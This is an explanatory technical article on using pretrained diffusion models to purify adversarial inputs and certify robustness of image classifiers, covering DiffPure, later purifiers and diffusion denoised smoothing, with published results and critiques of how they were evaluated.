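# Using diffusion models trained on clean data to defend against adversarial inputs

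## Diffusion models, adversarial examples and the idea of reuse

A diffusion model is a generative model, usually of images, that learns to recover data from copies mixed with Gaussian noise (random values drawn from a bell curve, separately for each pixel). It normally produces new images by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it. Since 2022, researchers have also used diffusion models to protect image classifiers and other systems against adversarial inputs, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The diffusion model's training data normally includes no such inputs, and many of the defences use the published weights unchanged.

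### Adversarial examples and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Starting with images that a network classified correctly, they used numerical optimization to search for the smallest change that would produce a different label. The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every image after an optimized change averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors. Examples built against one network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, so an attacker can develop an attack on their own model and then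 use it against someone else's.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed neural networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to their largely linear behaviour. In a linear function of thousands of pixels, tiny changes that all shift the output in the same direction add up. This explanation led to a fast, single-step attack that computes how the classifier's loss (its measure of error) depends on each pixel, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss.

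To compare defences, researchers fix in advance how large a perturbation may be. An l-infinity limit caps the change to any single pixel value, and an l2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard around the customary limits. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, these are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the l-infinity limit is 4/255. A perturbation within one kind of limit can exceed the other. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit.

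The values are conventions, and people dispute them. They are meant to allow only changes that preserve the true label, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found in a small human study that roughly 10% of successfully perturbed CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that simple detectors catch them almost every time. A robustness figure means little without its norm and limit, because the ranking of defences also depends on the limit. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the l2 limit on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Frontiers*, 17 defences moved by five places or more.

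Papers in this literature often report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the defended system classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack. An image should count as robust only if no permitted perturbation changes the answer, but checking this exactly is generally intractable. Experimenters run attacks instead, and a weak attack can miss a perturbation that would change the answer. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Croce and colleagues stress. Their leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and excludes classifiers with random components because randomness can defeat the standard attacks without adding real robustness. Most diffusion-based defences add random noise to the input, so they fall outside this standard test.

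Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only send queries or transfer examples from another network. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an early defended CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones. When a defence puts a generative model in front of a classifier, the attacker may know only the classifier or both models. An attack designed with knowledge of the whole defence is called an adaptive attack.

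### Adversarial training and what it costs

The network of Mądry and colleagues came from adversarial training, still the main alternative to the defences described here. They wrote the goal as a problem in two layers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, x for an image with label y, L for the loss, and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximization is an attack, which in practice takes several small gradient steps that raise the loss, with a correction after each to keep the perturbation inside S. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked images. The method works, and it has improved slowly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. Robustness also reduces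 clean accuracy. Bunzel reports an average drop of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, compared with normally trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture.

Adversarial training requires the owner of a classifier to retrain it, which takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as a normal one. Their best model reached 74% robust accuracy on a dataset of thumbnails in ten classes, and training it took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. They extrapolate that matching human performance this way would take about 10^30 operations. Someone who only has access to a classifier through a commercial interface cannot retrain it at all.

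Adversarial training also protects mainly against the perturbations in the set S. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) collected earlier published results for one architecture, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. The spatial attack in the last column shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the l2 limit is 1, twice the usual value.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | Spatial attack |
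|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial attack | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| Perceptual variant | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

The classifier trained against spatial attacks has practically no resistance to the other two. The perceptual variant, designed for unseen attacks, protects more evenly across attacks, but it is somewhat less accurate on clean inputs and somewhat less resistant to each attack than the classifier trained against that attack.

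### What a diffusion model learns

The training of a diffusion model begins with a recipe for spoiling images, the forward process. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, give it in this form:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The clean image is x, and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The timestep t determines α_t, which sets the mixture of image and noise and falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. The image is slightly grainy at small t, and practically nothing of it remains at the largest t. Dividing the equation by √α_t gives the original image plus noise of standard deviation σ, where σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t, so the same noise level can be given as either a timestep or a σ. For example, σ is 0.5 when α_t = 0.8.

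A training step takes a clean image, picks a timestep, draws the noise and mixes the two. The network receives the mixture x_t together with t and has to estimate the noise. The usual objective is the average squared error

E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

in which ε_θ is the network's estimate. Estimating the noise and estimating the image are equivalent tasks, since the forward equation gives one from the other: subtract √(1 − α_t) times the estimated noise from x_t, then divide by √α_t. Nie and colleagues describe the same training in terms of the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. For Gaussian noise the score is the expected noise with its sign reversed, divided by √(1 − α_t), so a network that predicts noise well also supplies the score.

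The estimate that minimizes squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t. This mean is sharp at low noise, when few clean images are plausible, but becomes blurry at high noise because many are. Generation therefore requires repeated denoising. The sampler starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, mixes that estimate with the current noisy image, adds a little fresh noise and moves to the next lower noise level. It produces a detailed image after several hundred or a thousand such steps.

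Diffusion models "trained on clean data" are trained on photographs that nobody has perturbed adversarially. During training, however, the network receives these photographs only with Gaussian noise added, at strengths from faint to overwhelming, and it learns only to remove that noise. The defences reuse this ability. An adversarial perturbation is not Gaussian noise, and the network is not trained to remove one. The usual defence therefore adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image first, which brings it close to the kind of input the network was trained to handle.

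The relative sizes of the noise and the perturbation make this plausible. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 has an l2 length of about 14, compared with 0.5 for a perturbation at the usual limit. However, the experiment with handwritten digits showed that larger noise does not guarantee removal of the perturbation's effect. A small perturbation can still have an effect under much larger noise if it consistently shifts the denoised result in one direction.

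### From purification to public diffusion models

Cleaning an input with a generative model before classifying it is older than the use of diffusion models for this purpose. The practice is called purification, and the generative model is the purifier. Defense-GAN, one of the early versions that Nie and colleagues list, used a generative adversarial network, which turns a short code into an image. Methods that use such a network generally find a code for the attacked image and classify the image generated from it. Another early method used an autoregressive model, which predicts pixels one after another. Later methods used energy-based models, which assign low numbers to realistic images, and moved the attacked image towards lower values in small, partly random steps.

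None of these caught up with adversarial training against attackers who knew the defence. Nie and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed for purifiers. The autoregressive method had 95% clean accuracy but only 9% robust accuracy. An energy-based purifier reached 54.9% robust accuracy, and a score-based one, a close relative of diffusion models, reached 70.0%. They attribute the shortfall to too little randomness in the process and to the generators of the time, such as adversarial networks that failed to cover the full variety of the data and energy-based models with poor image quality.

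A second line of work removes a different kind of noise, which the defence itself adds. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) wanted to protect a classifier that they could not retrain, such as a commercial image-recognition service. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, with a provable guarantee of robustness. Because an ordinary classifier fails on such noisy copies, they placed a custom-trained denoiser in front of it. Salman and colleagues say explicitly that the denoiser was meant to remove only the added Gaussian noise, not the adversarial perturbation. They describe this as reducing adversarial defence to Gaussian denoising.

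On ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% at an l2 size of about 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of images classified correctly with a proof that no perturbation of the stated size changes the label. The 31% result required only query access to the classifier, and full access raised it to 33%. A classifier retrained on noisy images reached 52%, considerably more than the denoiser achieved with an unchanged classifier. Salman and colleagues also had to train a separate denoiser for each noise level. One of their training objectives was the squared error between the original and the denoised image, which is essentially what a diffusion model minimizes across all noise levels at once. They got better results with an objective that rewarded the denoiser for preserving the classifier's label. This might have suggested that a diffusion model, whose training involves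 no classifier, would be a poor substitute.

By 2022, public diffusion models were good enough to test the idea. Nie and colleagues used them for purification in a method called DiffPure. Carlini and colleagues replaced Salman and colleagues' custom denoiser with a diffusion model and reported much higher certified accuracy, though they also used a stronger classifier.

A defence that reuses an existing diffusion model doesn't require retraining the classifier, and in principle it works with any classifier for the same kind of image, including one behind a commercial interface. The most demanding part of the work, training the diffusion model, has already been done. Carlini and colleagues, for example, used an ImageNet diffusion model with 552 million parameters that its developers had trained to generate pictures. Training on clean data also doesn't assume a particular attack, although whoever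 deploys the defence must still choose a noise level that suits the perturbations they expect. Some diffusion purifiers lack this last advantage. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes one for voice recordings, DAP, whose training requires a large collection of adversarial audio.

Researchers have since reused pretrained diffusion models as purifiers, denoisers within randomized smoothing, classifiers, feature extractors, and sources of extra images for adversarial training.

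## Cleaning an input by adding noise and denoising it

DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to an input, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, and gives the result to the classifier. Most later diffusion purifiers follow the same steps but change how much noise they add or how they remove it.

### The procedure

Time in DiffPure runs from t = 0, the clean image, to t = 1, practically pure noise. The defence has four steps.

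1. Choose a timestep t* between 0 and 1, once for all inputs. A larger t* means more noise.
2. Add noise to the input with the forward equation from the diffusion model's training, in which α(t*) sets the mixture of image and noise.
3. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0 in small steps of length Δ = 0.001. Each step changes the image as follows, where s_θ is the network's estimate of the score, β(t) is the rate at which the forward process adds noise, and z is fresh Gaussian noise: x ← x + ½β(t) · [x + 2s_θ(x, t)] · Δ + √(β(t)Δ) · z
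4. Give the result, x̂(0), to the unchanged classifier.

In the third step, the score term moves the image towards more probable images, and the x term reverses the slight fading that the forward process causes. With t* = 0.1, the loop calls the network 100 times. Two passes over the same input give slightly different results because of the random terms.

DiffPure starts denoising from a partly noised image whose broad shapes are still visible, whereas ordinary image generation starts from pure noise. Nie and colleagues reasoned that noise destroys small local structures, such as adversarial perturbations, before it destroys the shapes that determine the label. They used three public pretrained diffusion models, one each for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the face dataset CelebA-HQ, without further training.

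### What the two theorems establish

Two theorems accompany the method. For the first, let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, never grows as noise accumulates:

∂/∂t D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0

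Equality holds only when the two distributions are the same. So for any tolerance, there is a t* at which noised clean images and noised attacked images differ by less than that tolerance.

This theorem concerns whole collections of images. As *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that a given image keeps its label. Suppose an attacker could pair every cat photograph with a dog photograph and swap the two. The attacked collection would be identical to the clean one, so the divergence would be zero before any noise was added, yet every label would be wrong. The divergence is also zero at t = 1, where both collections are pure noise and no label can be recovered, so the theorem supports adding some noise but doesn't determine how much.

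The second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the original clean image x. Write ε_a for the perturbation and γ(t*) for half the integral of β from 0 to t*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ(t*)} − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

Here C_δ depends only on the number of pixel values and on δ, and C_s is twice the score's maximum length. Nie and colleagues use the bound to argue that t* must not be too large, since the last two terms grow with it. But the bound is therefore smallest at t* = 0, where the "purified" image is the attacked input and the bound equals the size of the perturbation. The theorem limits the damage that noising can do but does not cover its benefit. Together, the theorems make a trade-off plausible, but the best t* has to be found by experiment.

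### A worked example for CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 model's noise schedule determines how strong the added noise is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives the schedule for a model of the same type, in which the variance added per step rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. In continuous time, β(t) rises from 0.1 to 20 as t goes from 0 to 1. Its integral from 0 to 0.1 is about 0.11, so α(0.1) = e^−0.11, or about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.34 on the model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1, or 0.17 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255 changes a pixel by at most 0.031, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the perturbation can make.

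This comparison makes the noise look more effective than it is. The largest perturbation within that limit has an l2 length of 1.74. Along the perturbation's direction, the noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.17, so the perturbation shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations. A function that sums the pixels with the right weights could easily detect it. The added noise therefore can't erase such a perturbation, and the outcome depends on how the denoiser treats the part that remains.

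The second theorem guarantees very little at these values. With δ = 0.05 and pixels from 0 to 1, the first term of the bound is at most 1.74 and the second is about 13.8. The third depends on the length of the longest score. A network that estimates the noise well at t = 0.1 produces scores about 170 long on its own scale, so the third term is at least about 9. The total is about 25. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so two photographs picked at random are typically about 20 apart. The bound therefore allows the purified image to show something else entirely. With t* = 0, the bound would be at most 1.74.

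### The results of 2022

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarially trained classifiers of the same architecture. The last column gives the best of those trained without extra data.

| Dataset, classifier and limit | t* | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 0.1 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 65.24% |
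| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, l2 0.5 | 0.075 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, l-infinity 4/255 | 0.15 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 37.89% |

These figures are out of date. Lee and Kim used a stronger attack at the same l-infinity limit, which lowered the first result from 70.64% to 46.84%, well below the result for adversarial training.

The original tests were already more demanding than those of earlier purifiers. Nie and colleagues used AutoAttack with gradients for the whole system, averaged over 20 random passes. Each attack iteration needed between 50 and 150 network calls, so they tested only 512 images. Sampling so few images alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points, much more than the ±0.39 they report for the 70.64%. The sample also seems to have been slightly easier than the full test set, since the best adversarially trained rival scored 65.24% on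 the sample and 63.44% on the full set. Both defences faced the same images, so the choice of sample affects the comparison less than the absolute figures.

The choice of attack made a much larger difference, even within the paper. Images prepared against the classifier alone reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, but with DiffPure in front, accuracy was 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. In a separate test, accuracy was 85.04% under an attack designed only to make the diffusion model distort the image, and 75.91% when the same attack targeted the diffusion model and classifier together.

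The strongest argument for reusing a diffusion model trained on clean data was that it protected against several types of attack at once without having seen any of them. With a ResNet-50 classifier and t* = 0.125, Nie and colleagues measured 88.2% accuracy on clean inputs, 70.0% against l-infinity attacks of size 8/255, 70.9% against l2 attacks of size 1 and 55.0% against the spatial attack. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classifiers described earlier all did worse against each attack, though the one trained on spatial attacks came close on those. DiffPure's accuracies under attack are probably too high here as well, because the attacks used the same gradient calculation that Lee and Kim later found to be weak. Lower accuracies would not by themselves make the protection uneven across attack types, though.

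### Choosing the noise level

As t* grows, clean accuracy falls steadily, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. Nie and colleagues found this pattern for each attack on CIFAR-10, though robust accuracy peaked at a different t* for each. In their discussion, they give the best t* as 0.075 for l-infinity attacks, 0.1 for l2 and 0.15 for the spatial attack, but in their main experiments they use 0.1 for l-infinity and 0.075 for l2. They probably swapped the two values in the discussion, because they also explain there that the l2 attack disturbs the image least and so needs the least noise. On CelebA-HQ, where they allowed perturbations of 16/255 and the classifier only had to detect features such as eyeglasses, they used t* = 0.4 and 0.5.

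The best t* also depends on the strength of the attack used to find it. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with their stronger attack and faster, five-step denoising. Robust accuracy then rose until t* = 0.2, a noise level of about 0.36, which is twice that of the original setting. Someone who tunes t* against a weak attack may therefore choose too little noise. Lee and Kim add that proper validation is impossible in general, because the diffusion model's training includes no adversarial examples.

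Adding noise may not help a classifier that is already robust. Under the stronger attack, Lee and Kim found that one adversarially trained classifier had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with t* = 0.1, and 52.97% with t* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had reported the opposite, that DiffPure and adversarial training work better together than separately.

Purifying an image many times and combining the predictions can avoid part of the loss in clean accuracy, because the random errors of single passes tend to cancel. At t* = 0.2, Lee and Kim gained 8.17 percentage points of clean accuracy by using 40 passes, with robust accuracy about the same. This takes 40 times as much computation as a single pass.

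No single noise level suits every perturbation, because noise hides an image's fine grain before its broad shapes. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies (from broad, smooth variation to fine grain), but most of a photograph's contrast lies in its broad shapes. A purifier then generates new grain and copies the broad shapes from the input, along with any perturbation that is itself broad and smooth. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, tested a version of DiffPure against such a low-frequency attack, which keeps the image looking similar to the original instead of obeying the usual limits on pixel changes. Robust accuracy was 0%, though the test used only 64 images. DiffPure has a related weakness with colour corruptions, which Nie and colleagues concede it can't repair.

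### Guidance by the input

Adding more noise makes it harder to recover the right image. One remedy is to use the input to guide denoising. At every reverse step, a method called GDMP measures the distance between the current image and the input, then moves the image slightly in the direction that reduces that distance.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 with two measures of distance. The table gives robust accuracy under two attacks. The first replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation, and the second calculates gradients through a shortened version of the purifier.

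| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Approximate gradient | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Guidance improves accuracy on clean inputs because it pulls the denoised image toward the input, but when the input is attacked, this also restores the perturbation. The variants look almost equally robust under the approximate attack, so a designer who relied on it would have picked structural similarity guidance, which gives almost no real protection.

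### Several rounds with rising noise

GDMP also repeated the cycle of noising and denoising several times. Lee and Kim examined this separately and found that, with t* fixed at 0.1, each additional round raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. They then varied the amount of noise between rounds and found that starting with small amounts worked best, but they offer no theory to explain this.

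Their final method for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four with 30 noising steps, two with 50 and two with 125, where 100 steps correspond to t* = 0.1. It combines the predictions of ten complete passes. Against the stronger attack it reached 55.82% robust accuracy, nine points more than DiffPure, with the same clean accuracy of about 90%. The best adversarially trained classifier of that architecture in their comparison scored 66.01%. On ImageNet, where the last two rounds use 200 steps each, the eight-round method scored highest at 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 38.71% for DiffPure.

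The figures for the eight rounds are less certain than those for adversarial training. Calculating exact gradients through so many steps takes more memory than a graphics card has, so Lee and Kim attacked shortened versions of the process and reported the lowest accuracy they found. An attacker with exact gradients might reduce the accuracy further.

### Much more noise

Nguyen and colleagues raised the noise the most. Their method, NADD, builds on EDM, a later family of diffusion models that needs far fewer reverse steps. On CIFAR-10, NADD starts from a noise level of σ = 16, nearly fifty times that of DiffPure, whose t* = 0.1 corresponds to σ = 0.34. Ordinary denoising from σ = 16 would produce an unrelated picture.

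NADD therefore uses the input again during the reverse process, as GDMP does, but guides the image toward a target near the input rather than the input itself. The target is the input plus a random vector whose length lies between two limits, κ_min and κ_max, so the possible targets form a ring-shaped region around the input. In each reverse step, NADD moves the image a fraction w of the way to the target and takes a fraction 1 − w of the ordinary denoising step. The fraction w shrinks as the noise falls and becomes zero below a cut-off, set at σ = 0.585 in most of the experiments, after which NADD takes only ordinary denoising steps.

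The correction has to be switched off before denoising ends. When Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the process rebuilt the perturbation. Starting from a higher noise level did help, up to σ = 16. But the final part of denoising, with the correction off, begins at a noise level less than twice DiffPure's, and there is practically no protection without it. NADD therefore departs less from earlier practice than the fiftyfold increase in noise suggests.

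The accompanying proof also gives a much weaker guarantee for the ring's inner limit than for its outer limit. It shows that the result can stay within the outer limit with high probability, given suitable values of w. For the inner limit, which is meant to keep the result away from the perturbation, the guaranteed probability is only 1/(2√(2π)N), where N is the number of steps. With 38 steps, this is about 0.5%.

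In tests on CIFAR-10 with the same type of attack that Lee and Kim had used, NADD reached 59.52% robust accuracy, compared with 55.82% for the eight rounds. Nguyen and colleagues also claim a record of 44.23% on ImageNet, about two points above Lee and Kim's 42.15%, but the two figures come from different attacks. NADD was tested with AutoAttack, while Lee and Kim used their own attack, which usually lowers a purifier's accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, for example, NADD's accuracy is almost twelve points higher under AutoAttack, at 71.09%, so the ImageNet figures don't establish that NADD is more robust.

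### Searching for a clean image instead of sampling one

Another group of methods optimizes the input's pixels directly, instead of running the reverse process, until the image is more natural according to the diffusion model.

TARO, the method of Wesego and Rooshenas, uses pretrained EDM weights. In each iteration it makes two noisy copies of the current image, one with little noise and one with more, and denoises each in a single network call. The low-noise estimate u_f keeps details but may keep some of the perturbation, while the high-noise estimate u_c is smoother and less affected by it. TARO combines them into a target,

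u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

and moves the image towards it. At γ = 0 the target is the smooth estimate and at γ = 1 the detailed one. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the two, and 1.5 worked best against l-infinity attacks.

The high-noise estimate drops out of the target at γ = 1, so comparing this setting with γ = 1.5 shows how much combining the two estimates contributes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.93% at γ = 1 and 87.04% at γ = 1.5, a gain smaller than the reported variation between trials. Against l2 attacks the gain was larger, from 63.40% to 69.33%. Reaching 89.05% required an additional penalty on disagreement between the two estimates.

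All of these figures, including TARO's main result of 88.27% against l-infinity perturbations, come from an attack that approximates the gradient of the whole optimization in one step. Wesego and Rooshenas also ran AutoAttack with gradients through every iteration, and TARO's accuracy was 71.09%. An earlier optimization method that uses one noise level at a time scored 74.22% in the same test. With 128 test images, the standard error is about four points, which is too large to tell which method is better, but the results give no sign that combining noise levels helps. A hybrid version of TARO kept 87.50%. But it includes a second model of what perturbations look like, and training that model requires adversarial examples, so the hybrid loses the main advantage of a purifier trained only on clean data.

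PurSAMERE, by Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, searches the neighbourhood of the input for the image on which a pretrained score model makes the smallest errors. For an image x and noise level σ, the quantity to minimize is

R(x; σ) = E‖Ξ + σ · s_θ(x + σΞ; σ)‖²

where Ξ is Gaussian noise. Since σ · s_θ is the network's estimate of the noise with its sign reversed, R measures how badly the network estimates noise that the method has just added. For small σ and an accurate score s, it is approximately

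d + σ²‖s(x)‖² + 2σ² tr(∇s(x))

with d the number of pixel values. The second term is smallest where the score is zero, that is, where no small change makes the image more probable. The third favours peaks of the probability over valleys. PurSAMERE minimizes the worst value of R in a small region around each candidate, which avoids narrow dips caused by errors in the network.

The search uses fixed random numbers, which the attacker is assumed to know, so the same input always gives the same result. Hoang and colleagues consider this more reliable than a defence that depends on noise the attacker can't predict. The search radius takes over the role of t*. On CIFAR-10, increasing it from 2 to 3 raised robust accuracy from 48.17% to 69.08% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68%.

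Two details limit how far the 69.08% supports reusing the defence. Hoang and colleagues left the score model unchanged but trained the classifier on purified images as well as ordinary ones, so the defence isn't ready to put in front of an arbitrary classifier. Their strongest attacks also calculate gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure scored 81.45% under an attack that approximated the gradients and 46.84% under one that calculated them through the purifier. PurSAMERE's score may fall less, but a comparable test is needed to show that.

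### Running costs

Purification makes classification much slower. On an Nvidia V100 graphics card, Nie and colleagues took 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it at t* = 0.1, about 190 times as long. The time grows in proportion to t*, and Nie and colleagues rule out real-time use.

Nguyen and colleagues timed three methods on a newer card, the H100, with ImageNet pictures.

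| Method | Reverse steps | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 |
| Eight rounds (Lee and Kim) | 620 | 46.98 |
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 |

NADD is fast mainly because it uses the EDM model, which can work with fewer, longer steps. Having fewer steps also helps anyone testing the defence, because exact gradients through 29 steps fit into memory.

The optimization methods are slow because they run many updates on every image. Wesego and Rooshenas list this delay as a limitation of TARO. PurSAMERE makes 232 updates per image, each with two gradient calculations averaged over four noisy copies. This comes to 1,856 passes forwards and backwards through the score model for one 32-by-32-pixel image.

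## Proving robustness with an off-the-shelf denoiser

A purifier's robust accuracy can fall whenever someone finds a better attack, as DiffPure's did. Randomized smoothing, the technique for which Salman and colleagues trained their denoisers, gives a lower bound on robustness that holds against every attack up to a stated size. The proof depends on how often the classifier gives noisy copies of an input the same label.

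### How the certificate works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work relies on. Take any classifier f and a noise level σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the label c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

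Suppose f gives the top label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g gives the same label to every perturbed image x + δ whose perturbation has an l2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For example, 97.7% of the distribution lies below the point two standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

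The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud around it, and those of x + δ form an identical cloud shifted by ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that, like f, give the label to a share p of the first cloud, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the second has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It follows that f gives the label to at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the second cloud, which is more than one half whenever ‖δ‖ < R. For example, if f labels 95% of the noisy copies of x "cat" at σ = 0.5, then R is 0.82. After a perturbation of length 0.5, f must still label at least 74% of the copies "cat".

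No radius larger than R can be guaranteed without knowing more about f. For any perturbation longer than R, some classifier has the same vote shares on the original input but a different majority label on the perturbed one.

The formula also shows why DiffPure's noise level is too low for this kind of guarantee against the usual l-infinity attack on CIFAR-10. The largest permitted perturbation shifts the noisy image by about ten standard deviations of the noise, so the guarantee would hold only if f mislabeled no more than about one noisy copy in 10^23.

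### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, to pick a candidate label. It then classifies a larger, fresh batch, counts how many copies receive that label, and calculates a lower bound on p, normally with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it in place of p to calculate the radius, and returns the label and radius. Otherwise it abstains. An unlucky sample can produce a false certificate, but the probability of this is at most 0.1% per image.

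The number of copies also caps the radius. If all n copies agree, the confidence bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 10,000 copies this is 0.99931, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ, however good the classifier is. With 100,000 copies, the cap rises only to about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25, which is 4σ, would require about 220,000 copies, all in agreement.

### Adding the diffusion model

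The proof accepts any f, but the radius is only useful if f classifies noisy images well. Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model in place of Salman and colleagues' custom denoiser, and left both it and the classifier unchanged. They call the method diffusion denoised smoothing:

1. Choose σ and find the timestep t at which the diffusion model's training noise has the same relative strength, that is, where σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
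2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t. The result has the same mixture of image and noise as the model's training inputs at that timestep.
4. Call the diffusion model once and take its estimate of the clean image. This is one-shot denoising.
5. Classify the estimate with the ordinary classifier.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with fresh noise, count the labels, and calculate the radius from the count.

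These diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, but results in this field use a scale from 0 to 1. Distances are twice as long on the wider scale, so Carlini and colleagues halve the certified radius before reporting it. Their reported noise levels, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, fit their results only if they are also on the 0-to-1 scale. With a σ of 0.25, they certify CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75, but the same σ on the wider scale could certify at most 0.48 after halving. On the model's own scale, the noise levels are therefore 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, which correspond to α_t of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Even the lowest level, 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, is stronger than DiffPure's noise on CIFAR-10, which is 0.17 on that scale.

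### The results of 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined the public 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. They tested 1,000 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy at each l2 radius. The last row gives the best earlier result they list for specially trained classifiers.

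| Noise level | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
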